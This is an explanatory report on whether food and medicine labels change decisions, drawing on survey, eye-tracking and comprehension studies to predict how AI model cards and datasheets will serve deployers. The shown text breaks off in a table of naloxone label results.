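# Do labels on medicines and food change decisions, and what does that predict for AI model documentation?

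## What the labels and model documents are, and what it means for them to work

Labels on food and medicines give people facts about a product when they choose it or use it. Governments require most of these labels, and manufacturers write most of them. Their readers range from shoppers with a few seconds to spare to physicians choosing a treatment. Since 2018, many organisations that build AI systems have adopted similar documents, under names such as model card, datasheet and system card. They hope that people who deploy an AI system will choose suitable uses for it and add protections where it is weak. Researchers have spent decades measuring whether food and medicine labels change decisions, and much less time studying AI documents, so the research on labels may help predict whether AI documents will work. How well it does so depends first on what each document contains, who reads it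 and what would count as success.

### Labels on food

The Nutrition Facts panel is the standard table of calories and nutrients on packaged food in the United States. Manufacturers work out the figures and print them in a format set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines. The panel dates from 1994 and had its first major revision in 2016, according to *Learn How the Nutrition Facts Label Can Help You Improve Your Health*, a page from CDC, the US public health agency. The panel lists the serving size and the number of servings in the package at the top, then calories, then amounts of fat, sodium, sugars, fibre and several vitamins and minerals. Most nutrients also have a "% Daily Value", the share of a day's reference amount that one serving supplies. As a rule of thumb, 5% or less is low and 20% or more is high, according to FDA's *How to Understand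 and Use the Nutrition Facts Label*.

The FDA uses a frozen lasagna to show how the panel works. One cup has 280 calories and 850 milligrams of sodium, which is 37% of the Daily Value. The package holds four cups, so someone who eats all of it takes in 1,120 calories and 148% of the Daily Value for sodium. The serving size reflects what people typically eat and is not a recommendation, so shoppers have to calculate the totals for the amount they eat. The FDA intends the panel to help shoppers compare two products at the shelf and, later in the day, balance a food high in saturated fat with others that are low in it.

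Calorie labels bring one number from the panel into restaurants. FDA's *Menu Labeling Requirements* have required chains with 20 or more locations to show calories for standard items on menus and menu boards since May 2018, so diners see the number as they order. Restaurants must also provide the sodium and saturated fat content in writing, but only if a diner asks.

A front-of-pack label sums up a food's nutritional quality in a symbol, grade or warning. *A scoping review of assessment of front of pack labeling policy implementation* separates interpretive labels, such as traffic lights and warnings, from labels that only present numbers. Since June 2016, Chile has required black octagonal warnings on foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Global Food Research Program's *Front-of-package labels around the world* (2026) maps ten countries with mandatory warning policies.

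In 2017, France adopted Nutri-Score, a voluntary label that grades food from a dark green A to a dark orange E. Santé publique France, the national public health agency that created the logo, explains the calculation in *Nutri-Score*. Calories, saturated fat, sugars, salt and (in drinks) sweeteners worsen the score, while fibre, protein, fruit, vegetables and legumes improve it, all measured per 100 grams or millilitres. Companies register, work out their products' grades with a published calculator, and may print the logo without waiting for the agency's approval.

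The United States does not yet require a front-of-pack label. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a "Nutrition Info box" that would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as Low, Med or High. The cut-offs in the FDA's *Learn More About the Proposed Nutrition Info Box* (2025) match the panel's rule of thumb. On 3 December 2026, a former FDA official was still urging the government to finalize the proposal (Mayne, 2026, *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*).

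### Labels on medicines

A package leaflet is the printed information for patients inside a medicine box. In the European Union every pack contains one, and the manufacturer writes it to a standard template. Its main purpose, according to *Patient information leaflets* (Herber, Gies and colleagues, 2014), is to tell patients how to take the medicine, what precautions to observe and which side effects may occur. Patients usually see the leaflet at home, after a doctor has chosen the medicine and a pharmacist has handed it over. The decisions left to them are whether and how to take it, and when to seek help.

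The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, supplies templates, and its *Product-information requirements* cover standard headings and stock phrases in every official language. Since November 2005, EU rules have also required companies to test on readers whether the leaflet for a newly authorised medicine is readable. The standard, according to *Information on medicinal products* from EUPATI, a European patient-education programme, is that patients can find important information, understand it and act appropriately. EUPATI describes the leaflet as a summary for patients. Health professionals have a separate, more detailed document, the Summary of Product Characteristics.

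Some EU countries may stop including paper leaflets with medicines. A new EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), with a transition expected until 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. Packs will carry electronic information alongside the paper, according to *Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines* by BEUC, the European consumer organisation. A member state may drop the paper version after consulting patients' organisations and health professionals, but patients there can ask a pharmacy for a free printed copy.

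In the United States, the FDA requires a Medication Guide for certain prescription medicines that carry serious risks. The manufacturer writes this handout, the FDA approves it, and the pharmacist gives it to the patient with the medicine. The regulation allows the FDA to require one if the handout could help prevent serious harm, if knowing about a serious risk could affect a patient's decision to take the medicine, or if the medicine works properly only when patients follow the directions closely.

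Non-prescription medicines in the United States carry a Drug Facts label on the outside of the package. The manufacturer prints the information under fixed headings: active ingredient, purpose, uses, warnings, directions, other information and inactive ingredients. People can buy these medicines without seeing a doctor, so they have to judge for themselves whether a medicine suits them when they are in the store, and how much to take when they are at home.

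A boxed warning is the strongest warning in US prescribing information, the technical document that a manufacturer writes and the FDA approves for each prescription drug. It appears at the top, inside a black border, for prescribers to read when they choose a treatment. It may contain advice against giving the drug to certain patients, or instructions to run regular blood tests on those who take it. Of all these labels, it is the closest to what the writers of AI documents have in mind, because its reader is a trained person who makes decisions for others.

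### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

A model card is a structured document on a trained AI model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, nearly all of them then at Google, proposed a record of one to two pages to go with every released model. Their template has nine sections:

- model details: who built it, when, which version, what type, under what licence
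- intended use: the main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope
- factors that may alter performance, such as groups of people, types of camera or lighting
- metrics: the measures of performance, and the thresholds at which the model decides
- evaluation data
- training data, as far as the developer can disclose it
- quantitative analyses: test results for each factor, alone and in combination
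- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

One of their two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The intended uses include finding smiling photos automatically, but not detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only how a face looked. The test results show that when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues use such figures to advise that the model may suit an application that collects fun moments, where missing a smile matters more than a false alarm, but may be a poor fit for a diverse audience. The card for the other example, a model that scores online comments for toxicity, advises against fully automated moderation and so calls for a human moderator as a safeguard.

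The proposal describes how many kinds of reader could use a model card. Organisations can use it to decide whether to adopt a model, and to compare it with rivals on fairness as well as accuracy. Software developers can adjust the design of a product that relies on the model's predictions. People with some knowledge of machine learning can learn about extra rules and constraints to place on the model, and people affected by the model can use the card to seek redress. Mitchell and colleagues based the section on out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys, and on similar disclaimers for electronic parts. For the breakdown of results by group, they cited medicine, where the FDA has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998. They acknowledged that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they left the study of how readers interpret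 and use the information to future work.

A datasheet documents a dataset, much as a model card documents a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first circulated the idea in March 2018 and describe it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2020). They borrowed the name and form from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They saw the same danger in data as in a capacitor, whose small flaws may be harmless in one circuit and ruinous in another. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions on uses cover whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, and what a future user could do to reduce harm.

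Gebru and colleagues want datasheets to help users choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it by accident. They also want dataset creators to reflect on their choices while there is still time to change them, so they oppose automating the answers and want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data. They warn that a datasheet proves nothing about a dataset's contents and that creators cannot foresee every use.

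System cards are longer reports that AI laboratories publish with their models. They typically describe tests for dangerous abilities, testers' attempts to provoke harmful output, and the measures the laboratory took in response. OpenAI published an early one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and some exceed a hundred pages. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, so its system card covers more about the model's behaviour and less about any one setting.

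### What a deployer has to decide

Suppose a hospital buys a model that uses pulse, temperature and blood tests to estimate how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company that trained the model and writes its documentation is the developer. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the model and decides what for and under what conditions. In the United States, the purchase might also fall under a federal rule that required certified health-record software to show 31 standard facts, called source attributes, about a predictive tool.

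A model card could inform two of the hospital's decisions. The first is whether to buy the predictor and how to use it. The hospital could run it on every ward or only in intensive care, and could let an alert prompt a nurse to check the patient or trigger an order for antibiotics. The second decision is which safeguards to add. The hospital could test the predictor on its own past records before switching it on, have a clinician review each alert, limit who can change the settings, or monitor every month how many cases the system misses. If the card changes neither decision, it has not worked in the sense used here, though it may still have been useful to an auditor or a court.

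### From publication to decision

Six steps separate a published document from a changed decision. Someone has to deliver the document to the reader, who then has to open it, find the fact that bears on the decision, understand it, believe it, and act on it. EU leaflet testing covers finding and understanding the fact, and aims to cover acting on it. The testing starts with a person who already has the leaflet.

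Losses at each step multiply. Suppose 100 hospitals buy the sepsis predictor, and the one important fact in its model card is that the model misses many cases among patients who have just had surgery. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Share of the remaining hospitals that pass | Hospitals left |
|---|---|---|
| The card reaches the hospital | 90% | 90 |
| Someone with a say in the decision opens it | 70% | 63 |
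| That person finds the fact about surgery | 75% | 47 |
| They understand it | 80% | 38 |
| They believe it applies to their hospital | 85% | 32 |
| The hospital changes a use or adds a safeguard | 60% | 19 |

At least six in ten of the hospitals that reach each step pass it, but only 19 of the original 100 act. If clearer writing made every reader who found the fact understand it, the total would rise only to 24. Even if 90% passed each of the six steps, only 53 would act. A high score on a comprehension test is by itself weak evidence about decisions, because participants don't have to obtain or open the document themselves.

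The 19 may also overstate the effect. Perhaps eight of those hospitals would have tested the predictor on their own surgical patients without any card, in which case the card changed 11 decisions. A document can also change a decision for the worse, as when a patient reads a leaflet and stops taking a medicine they need. In an organisation, one person rarely carries out all the steps. A purchasing officer may receive the card, a data scientist may understand it and a committee may decide, so the fact may not reach the people who need it. However, one careful reader can protect every patient in the hospital.

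### Readers and producers

All of this concerns reader response, a change in what people choose or do because they read a label or document. Labels can also work through producer response, when a maker changes a product because its properties must be disclosed. The World Health Organization's *Nutrition labelling* describes front-of-pack labels as a way to guide shoppers, and counts favourable changes to the composition of food as an additional benefit. When the FDA announced its Nutrition Info box, Jim Jones, then its deputy commissioner for food, also thought manufacturers might make their products healthier. A soup with 21% of the Daily Value of sodium per serving would rate High under the proposed cut-offs, and its maker could move it to Med by cutting that to 19%. Everyone who buys the soup would then eat less salt, including those who never look at the box. If a country buys less salt,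 either response could be the cause, and sales totals alone cannot separate them.

Under the proposals for AI documents, preparing one could also lead makers to improve their products. Version 1 of the toxicity model performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its makers had largely corrected this by version 5. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams that prepare a model card for every launch may find and fix such faults earlier. Gebru and colleagues expect some dataset creators to change how they collect data after reading the datasheet questions. Neither benefit depends on a deployer reading the document. A hospital benefits from a better sepsis predictor even if nobody there reads the model card, but it still has to work out for itself which wards to use the predictor in and what checks to add.

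## Surveys, eye tracking and pharmacy visits: how many people get and read labels

Researchers have used surveys, eye tracking, and pharmacy visits by trained shoppers to measure whether labels reach people and whether people look at them. These are the first two steps from a label's publication to a decision. Most people say they read labels at least sometimes, but researchers who watch them see much less reading, especially of the details.

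### What people say about food labels

In a US federal health survey, interviewers asked adults how often they use the Nutrition Facts panel "when deciding to buy a food product". *Who Regularly Uses the Nutrition Facts Label?* (Restrepo, 2025) reports that 79% answered always, most of the time or sometimes between 2017 and March 2020, up from 62% in 2005–06 but about the same as the 80% in 2009–10. About 21,700 people answered the question over four rounds. Restrepo, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, counts all of the 79% as regular users, which is generous for those who answered "sometimes". More people said they regularly use the calorie count (74%) than the serving size (63%), although a calorie count means little without the serving size.

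The FDA surveyed 4,398 adults in autumn 2019 and gave half of them the nutrition questions. In *Consumer Behaviors, Knowledge, and Perceptions Related to the Nutrition Facts Label*, Wu, Lando and colleagues report that 87% said they ever look at the panel. When buying a food for the first time, 23% said they always use it, 34% most of the time and 31% sometimes. These percentages seem to leave out people who never look, because they add up to 88%, while Restrepo puts the same three answers at 76% of all adults. On that basis, about one adult in five always checks the panel on a new food. The true share may be lower, because only 28% of the people invited took part, and those who care about food were probably more willing to answer.

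Some surveys report higher figures because they ask only people who already read labels. IFIC's *Americans' Perceptions of Nutrition Labels* (June 2026), an industry-funded survey, covered Facts Up Front, a voluntary front-of-pack label that food companies created. Food Safety Magazine reports that 88% use it to guide purchases, but that is 88% of people who know the label and actively check labels, not of all shoppers.

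### What shoppers look at

In *Location, location, location* (2011), Graham and Jeffery compared what people say about reading labels with what they look at. In spring 2010 they brought 203 adults to a clinic at the University of Minnesota and showed each of them 64 foods on a computer, one at a time. Participants clicked to say whether they would buy each food, while a camera recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. The screen had three columns: the Nutrition Facts panel, a picture with the ingredients, and a description with the price. Participants knew that the camera was tracking their eyes, but not that the researchers were interested in nutrition. A line of the panel counted as viewed if a participant looked at it for at least 50 milliseconds, roughly the minimum for reading anything. Afterwards participants answered questions about their usual shopping.

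*Consumers don't pay as much attention to nutrition fact labels* (Medical Xpress, 2011) gives results for individual lines of the label, and *Study: Why People Don't Read Nutrition Labels* (Time) adds figures for the whole panel.

| Part of the panel | Said they almost always look at it | Looked at it for almost every food |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 33% | 9% |
| Total fat | 31% | about 1% |
| Serving size | 26% | about 1% |
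| Sugar | 24% | about 1% |
| Trans fat | 20% | about 1% |
| Any part of the panel | 26% | 37% |

People claimed to read single lines far more often than they did, but in the last row the actual figure is higher than the claimed one. Graham and Jeffery think this is because the panel on the screen was already facing the participants. In a store, a shopper usually has to pick up the package and turn it round.

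The two columns also measure slightly different things, since one covers people's normal shopping and the other covers an hour in a laboratory where nobody paid for any food. Someone who always checks the calories on a new cereal might see no reason to check them on frozen peas. So the table is poor evidence of how much people exaggerate about their own shopping. It is better evidence that many people who look at a label take in only a small part of it, because the average participant read only the top five lines.

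Participants who had the panel in the centre of the screen read at least part of 61% of the labels, compared with 37% when it was on the left and 34% on the right. In a companion paper on the same participants, *Predictors of nutrition label viewing during food purchase decision making* (2011), Graham and Jeffery report that people spent about 1.1 seconds on the average panel and about twice as long on the description of the food. They looked longest at the panels of foods whose healthiness is hard to guess, such as pizza, soup and yoghurt, and least at those of fruit and vegetables.

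Less evidence comes from real stores. Grunert, Wills and Fernandez-Celemin (2010) watched shoppers in the United Kingdom. Only about one in four looked at nutrition information when choosing food, according to Graham and Jeffery. The same shoppers looked at the front of a package about 66% of the time and at other parts about 12%, which is one argument for front-of-pack labels.

A later experiment with eye-tracking glasses, summarised by Healthy Eating Research, supports that argument only in part. Overall, 63% of participants viewed a front-of-pack label and 42% viewed a Nutrition Facts panel. But only 27% looked at a front-of-pack label when no sign explained the labels, compared with 95% when there was a sign. Putting a label on the front therefore doesn't guarantee that people notice it, though more people may notice a new label after its first months, once they know what it is.

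### Who says they read package leaflets

Surveys of package leaflets give even more varied results, partly because researchers count readers differently. Al Jeraisy, Alshammari and colleagues (2023), in *Utility of patient information leaflet and perceived impact of its use*, surveyed 1,138 adults in Saudi Arabia through social media in April and May 2020. Of these, 91% said they had ever read a leaflet, but only 56% of those readers, or about half of the whole sample, said they always or usually did. The paper also cites a Palestinian survey with a reading rate of 74%, which counts only people who read the leaflet always or most of the time. By that standard, the Saudi sample had the lower reading rate, despite its higher headline figure.

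The Saudi survey also excluded people who couldn't read a leaflet or had no internet access, and about 70% of its participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Reported rates in the other countries that Al Jeraisy and colleagues list range from 40% to 97%.

Loh, Woo and colleagues surveyed 387 people who were waiting for prescriptions at a Kuala Lumpur hospital in 2023 (*Acceptance of Electronic Labeling for Medicinal Product Information Among Malaysian Hospital Patients*, 2024). About a fifth said they don't look for written information on their medicines. Of the remaining 312, 13% always read the package insert, 38% sometimes do, 40% read it only with a new medicine and 9% never read it. Most of the 312 named the internet as their source of written information, and 35% named the insert. The share was similar in *Public Perception of Pharmacists in Poland*, where 33% of respondents said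 they look to leaflets for information on using medicines. Asking people where they go for information seems to produce a much lower figure than asking whether they have ever read a leaflet.

The share of patients found to read a leaflet can depend heavily on what counts as reading. In *Outcome of illustrated information leaflet on correct usage of asthma-metered dose inhaler*, Wrench, van Dyk and colleagues (2019) interviewed 55 patients at a clinic in the rural Eastern Cape, South Africa. Of these, 52 (95%) had looked at the manufacturer's inhaler leaflet, but only 6 (11%) had read the text and only 1 claimed to have understood it.

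Few of these patients ignored the leaflet out of indifference. Thirty-two said they couldn't read, and eight said the text wasn't in their home language. The researchers also gave the same patients a simpler illustrated leaflet in isiXhosa and English. Over half said they could understand the pictures, and 26 later said they had read the text. That number may be too high, because the researcher who asked patients what they thought of the leaflet had also explained it to them in person. Forty-five patients said that relatives or friends had read the new leaflet, so people who can't read a label may still learn what it says from others.

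### Whether the leaflet arrives

Surveys rarely show whether people received a leaflet. In 2008 the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy tested whether patients in the United States received the leaflets that publishing companies write and pharmacies print. These are separate from the Medication Guides that the FDA requires. Trained shoppers posed as patients with newly diagnosed diabetes and high blood pressure. They filled prescriptions for lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine, at 365 pharmacies in 41 states, and for metformin, a diabetes medicine, at 364.

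Twenty-two pharmacies, or 6%, gave the shoppers nothing in writing beyond the directions on the container. The true share was probably between 3.6% and 8.5%, allowing for sampling error. The study left out mail-order pharmacies, so its results don't cover patients who get all their prescriptions by mail.

The 6% of pharmacies that gave out no leaflet are a small problem compared with how many people get a leaflet but don't read it. The other pharmacies count as having delivered one, but their leaflets ranged from 33 words, which leaves little room for warnings, to 2,482. Experts scored each leaflet against a list of criteria, and only 8% earned at least 60% of the points for being legible and easy to understand.

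Patients can be less likely to get a leaflet when they don't collect their own medicines. Loh and colleagues cite a survey by the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists in which 55% of respondents said that hospital patients don't receive leaflets, presumably because staff take the medicine out of its box. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, reviewed 27 studies of rules on patient information. They complain that studies of how such rules work in practice often record that a patient was given a document without checking that the patient read it.

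### When people read, and why they don't

People read most when a product is new to them. In the Saudi survey, 60% of readers said they read the leaflet with every new prescription, and only 13% said they read it with all their medicines. This makes reading rates hard to interpret. Someone who collects the same tablets every month and reads only the first leaflet counts as a reader in a survey, despite reading one of the twelve leaflets they got that year. That may be enough, because the main decision comes at the start, but they would miss any warning the manufacturer added later.

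Women and people with more education are more likely to say they read labels. Restrepo found that men were 13 percentage points less likely than women to be regular users of the Nutrition Facts panel, other characteristics being equal. People with at least four years of college were 21 points more likely to be regular users than people who hadn't finished high school. In the Saudi survey, 96% of women and 83% of men had read a leaflet.

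Some of these differences may reflect what people are willing to claim. Graham and Jeffery found few differences between groups when they measured eye movements, and the college graduates in their study tended to look at labels less than the other groups. But their sample included only 24 men and 19 people with no college education, too few to detect small differences.

Many people who don't read labels think they already know enough. Food Business News reports that in an earlier FDA survey, 22% of adults rarely or never used the Nutrition Facts panel, and half of these said they felt no need to. In the Saudi survey, the most common reason for not reading leaflets, at 59%, was that a doctor or pharmacist had already explained enough. The Malaysian patients complained more about the document itself. Of 48 who gave a reason, 15 said it was too long, 10 that the print was too small and 9 that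 they couldn't follow the medical terms. Only 3 said their doctors had told them what they needed to know.

Fear keeps others from reading, or from reading to the end. In 2009, Herber and colleagues held six discussion groups in Germany with 35 patients who took medicines for diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Almost all found their leaflets frightening, mainly because of the long lists of side effects. Some stopped reading and some threw the leaflet away. Others read it and stopped taking the medicine, which came up in five of the six groups. One man had told his anxious wife to "throw the patient information leaflet away and take the tablets". The groups were too small to show how common such reactions are, but in a larger German survey that Herber and colleagues cite, a quarter of participants said they had stopped taking a medicine after reading about possible side effects.

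### Why readers can't be compared with non-readers

Restrepo compared adults who regularly use the Nutrition Facts panel with other adults, adjusting for age, sex, education, income, place of residence and several other characteristics. The regular users ate 191 fewer calories a day, about 9% of the average intake, but this difference may not be an effect of the label.

People choose whether to read labels, so readers and non-readers could eat differently even if labels had no effect. In an invented example where labels change nothing, 50 of 100 shoppers watch their diet and eat 2,000 calories a day, and the other 50 eat 2,400. If 45 of the careful shoppers and 25 of the others read labels, the readers average 2,143 calories and the non-readers 2,333. That gap of 190 calories is almost the same as the real one. Adjusting for income or education wouldn't remove the gap unless they captured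 how much each person cares about their diet.

Restrepo's figures point towards this explanation. The biggest relative difference was in alcohol. Regular label users drank 26 fewer calories of it a day, or 32% of the average intake. US rules don't require nutrition labels on alcoholic drinks, though some makers add them. Sodium is on the nutrition panel, but the difference in sodium intake was only 3%. It seems likelier that people who are careful about both food and alcohol also read labels, though reading food labels might make people more careful about drinking too. Restrepo accepts that healthier eaters may simply seek out the information more.

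Comparing patients who read medicine leaflets with patients who don't could mislead in either direction. Careful patients may both read the leaflet and take their tablets on time, which would make reading look more useful than it is. But 8% of the Saudi readers said they turn to the leaflet when they have side effects, and those people would make reading look harmful. Comparing hospitals that read model cards with hospitals that don't would have the same problem, because more careful hospitals would be more likely to read them.

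Asking readers how a label affected them is no more reliable. In the Saudi survey, 65% of readers said that leaflets made them follow their treatment more closely and 9% said less closely, but people who misjudge how often they read a calorie count may also misjudge how reading affects them. Eye tracking avoids that problem but doesn't show whether the label changed the decision. Graham and Jeffery found that participants looked at the panel less often for foods they chose to buy than for foods they rejected, but when they did look, they looked longer for the foods they chose. The panel might have persuaded them, or they might have spent longer on foods they already wanted.

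Reading rates limit how many people's choices a label can directly change. If one shopper in four looks at nutrition information, it can change the choices of at most a quarter of shoppers this way, and probably far fewer. To measure how many choices it changes, researchers have to vary who gets the label and compare everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, whether or not they read it.

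## Comprehension tests: what readers find, understand and miss

Someone who opens a label still has to find the fact they need and understand it. Researchers test both steps by giving people a label and asking questions about it. Yang and colleagues published a review in October 2026 of 27 studies, most of them tests of this kind. The studies date from 2001 to 2024 and cover medicine information in Europe, the United States and Australia. The review included only studies of something a regulator requires or endorses, such as a template, a standard wording or a testing rule.

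The studies differed too much to combine into one average. Instead, the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, from high to very low.

| Outcome | Certainty | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Moderate | Several comparisons agree, but most redesigns changed many things at once |
| Judging how likely side effects are | Moderate | Experiments repeatedly found large effects, but on beliefs rather than health |
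| Understanding and knowledge | Low | Tests varied, and readers failed critical questions despite good averages |
| Behaviour | Low | One placebo trial, plus studies of what people expected or intended |
| Medication errors and harm | Very low | No study compared them directly |

A low rating doesn't mean the effect is small. None of the 27 studies compared rates of medication errors or injuries, so better leaflets might prevent many or none. The reviewers also didn't register their methods in advance, so they had more freedom in how they grouped and judged the results.

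### Finding the right passage

Readers seem to have more trouble finding information in leaflets than understanding it. Pander Maat and Lentz (2010) gave people three EU leaflets and questions to answer from them. According to Yang and colleagues, readers located 75% of the topics and understood about 90% of what they found, so they found and understood about 68% of the topics. Perfectly clear sentences would have raised that only to 75%, while finding every topic would have raised it to 90% if readers had understood them at the same rate.

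Part of the problem comes from the EU template, which fixes the headings and their order. Pander Maat and Lentz also tested the template's headings by showing 46 Dutch readers a dummy leaflet in which only the headings were legible. Only 35% picked the right heading to find out whether they could drink alcohol with the medicine, and 41% picked the right one for how long to wait between doses. Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015), in *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, then compared the EU template with one of their own.

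Researchers tested a new template for medicine leaflets against the EU template with 128 people in Britain and the Netherlands. The new template had more headings, with more specific wording, and put the directions for taking the medicine before the warnings. Participants heard questions such as whether someone with heart problems could use the medicine, and pointed to the heading where they expected the answer. When the leaflet text was readable, participants found an average of 15.7 of 21 topics (75%) with the EU template and 17.3 (82%) with the new one. When they could read only the headings, the averages were 15.1 and 15.9.

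Several of the new headings helped. More people found the information on check-ups when there was a "Tests" heading, and on unused tablets when there was a heading for disposal. Other changes sent some readers to the wrong section. Some who were looking for advice on pregnancy went to a heading for people who should check with their doctor, although pregnancy had its own heading further down. The new template also split the directions under four headings, including "How much to take" and "When to take", and about 15% of readers chose the wrong one when looking for the time of day.

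An earlier and much smaller test in Yang and colleagues' review had a similar result. Dickinson, Raynor and Duman (2001) gave one group of 20 consumers a leaflet based on a European Commission model and another group of 20 a redesigned one. They wanted at least 16 people in each group to find and understand each of 15 points. The Commission-based leaflet met that target on three points and the redesigned one on eight, so even the better leaflet missed it on almost half.

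The nine headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards could cause the same problem. Hospital staff who want to know how a sepsis predictor performs on patients who have had surgery might reasonably look under factors, evaluation data, quantitative analyses or caveats.

### What patients understand of a Medication Guide

Wolf, King and colleagues, in *Usability of FDA-Approved Medication Guides* (2012), examined 185 of the handouts that the FDA requires with risky medicines. The average guide had 1,923 words, and the longest had 8,526. Most required the reading level of a 15- to 17-year-old. None had a summary, and only one passed a standard checklist of whether text suits readers with limited literacy. The 32 guides that the researchers had also analysed in 2006 were no shorter or easier to read by 2010.

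They then tested three of the guides on 449 patients at two clinics in Chicago. The guides covered Ritalin tablets, liquid morphine and Aranesp, an injection for anaemia. Patients looked over each guide for two minutes and then answered questions with the guide in front of them and no time limit. Their average score was 52.7 out of 99. Patients with adequate literacy averaged 64.3, those with marginal literacy 37.8 and those with low literacy 24.9. Adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics reduced the gap between low and adequate literacy from 39 points to 24.

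The 99 points came from only 39 questions, so many questions must have called for several answers, and a patient who named only some of the side effects would have earned part of the marks. The score therefore doesn't mean that patients got half the questions wrong. About half the patients had no experience with any of the three medicines and may not have tried as hard as someone about to take one. Still, patients who read well missed about a third of the points, even though they had the answers in front of them.

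Manufacturers have found similar gaps when testing their own guides. Yang and colleagues report that in 66 assessments companies submitted to the FDA, patients' average score on the medicine's main risks was 64%, and only 20 assessments reached the 80% target.

People who receive the guides rate them much more favourably. The review includes a national survey in which 3,852 US adults said they had received a Medication Guide. Of these, 85% rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to read, and 87% rated it in the same range for ease of understanding. Both figures include people who chose "about average", so the share who found the guides easy must be lower.

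Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding. *Factors that Facilitate and Hinder the Comprehension of Patient Information Leaflets (PILs)* (Medina-Córdoba, Cadavid and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 studies and found that participants tended to think they understood more than they did. They did especially badly on interactions with other medicines and on contraindications (reasons not to take the medicine).

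Leaflet writers can get much higher scores if they test drafts on readers as they write. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* describes leaflets for 17 products that were written this way. Across 1,197 participants, average scores were at least 86% for every product, even among people with low health literacy. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from Chicago, because scores also depend on the questions, and writers who choose the questions may favour points their leaflet explains well.

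### Why "common" misleads

EU leaflets sort side effects into five frequency bands, from "very common" to "very rare". Officially, a "common" side effect occurs in 1% to 10% of people who take the medicine, and a "rare" one in 0.01% to 0.1%. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in an experiment that Yang and colleagues include, tested these words on 120 heart patients in Leeds who were taking statins. Each patient read about one side effect, described with either a word or a number, and estimated how likely they were to get it.

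| Side effect | Description in words | Average estimate | Description in numbers | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "common" | 34.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "rare" | 18.0% | 0.04% | 2.1% |

Patients misread frequency words such as "common" because they don't know the official definitions and rely on everyday meanings. In a survey of 1,003 adults in England, 81% thought a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10. That is the official meaning of "very common", which 84% interpreted the same way.

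Numbers reduced the error but didn't remove it. Patients who read that the risk of pancreatitis was 0.04% gave estimates that were about 50 times too high on average, although a few very high guesses can raise an average a lot. In a trial with 339 people, those who saw the word next to the number gave higher estimates for every side effect than those who saw the number alone.

Other experiments support the basic finding. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies of more than 750 people, in which verbal descriptions led to "gross overestimation of risk". Overestimating the risk might affect whether people take their medicine. *Words or numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis, pooled five comparisons and found that people who saw numbers said they would be more willing to take the medicine or stay on it. But they were responding to a scenario, so their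 answers may not match what they would do.

A precise number can also mislead if readers have nothing to compare it with. Leaflets list complaints that people reported while taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused them. In trial results for a contraceptive pill, 18.4% of women on the pill had headaches, compared with 20.5% on a placebo. *Understanding adverse drug reactions in package leaflets* describes a test in which researchers showed both figures to 27 health science students and asked how many women out of 100 would get headaches because of the pill. No student answered zero, although the figures gave no sign that the pill caused headaches.

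### Repeating an instruction and applying it

Some people can repeat an instruction but can't follow it. Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed 395 US patients the labels on five medicine bottles and asked how they would take each one (*Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels*, 2006). One label told them to take two tablets by mouth twice daily. Among patients with low literacy, 71% could state this correctly, but only 35% could count out the four tablets they would need for a day.

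Labels may be easier to understand if they say when to take each dose, as in "2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening". *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a 2021 review, includes a pilot trial of such labels with 76 hospital patients. Overall the new labels made no clear difference, but patients who said they found instructions hard to understand did better with them. The trial was too small to establish whether the labels help.

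Scores also depend heavily on how complicated the instruction is. In *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005) asked 130 patients in Toronto to interpret five stickers of the kind pharmacists put on pill bottles. Everyone understood three of them completely. The other two were the most complex, and 34% to 55% of the answers for those were completely correct.

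Reading nutrition labels also takes arithmetic. *Patient Understanding of Food Labels* (Rothman et al., 2006) tested 200 primary care patients in the United States, 89% of whom said they used food labels. On average, they answered 69% of the questions correctly. Fewer than half could work out how much carbohydrate was in a 20-ounce bottle of soda that contained 2.5 servings, which meant multiplying two numbers on the label, the carbohydrate per serving and the number of servings. Under FDA rules revised in 2016, a bottle of that size counts as one serving, so shoppers no longer have to do this calculation.

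### Good averages and missed steps

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, and the person who gives it is often a friend or relative reading the instructions for the first time. To help manufacturers sell it without a prescription, the FDA wrote a model label with pictures and only the essential information. In 2018 its contractors tested the label on 710 people, including 430 who used opioids or knew someone who did. Participants read the label at their own pace and then explained what they would do for a friend who had overdosed. The results are in FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*.

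| What the participant had to say they would do | Share who did |
|---|---|
| Check for signs of an overdose | 95.8% |
| Give a first dose | 98.2% |
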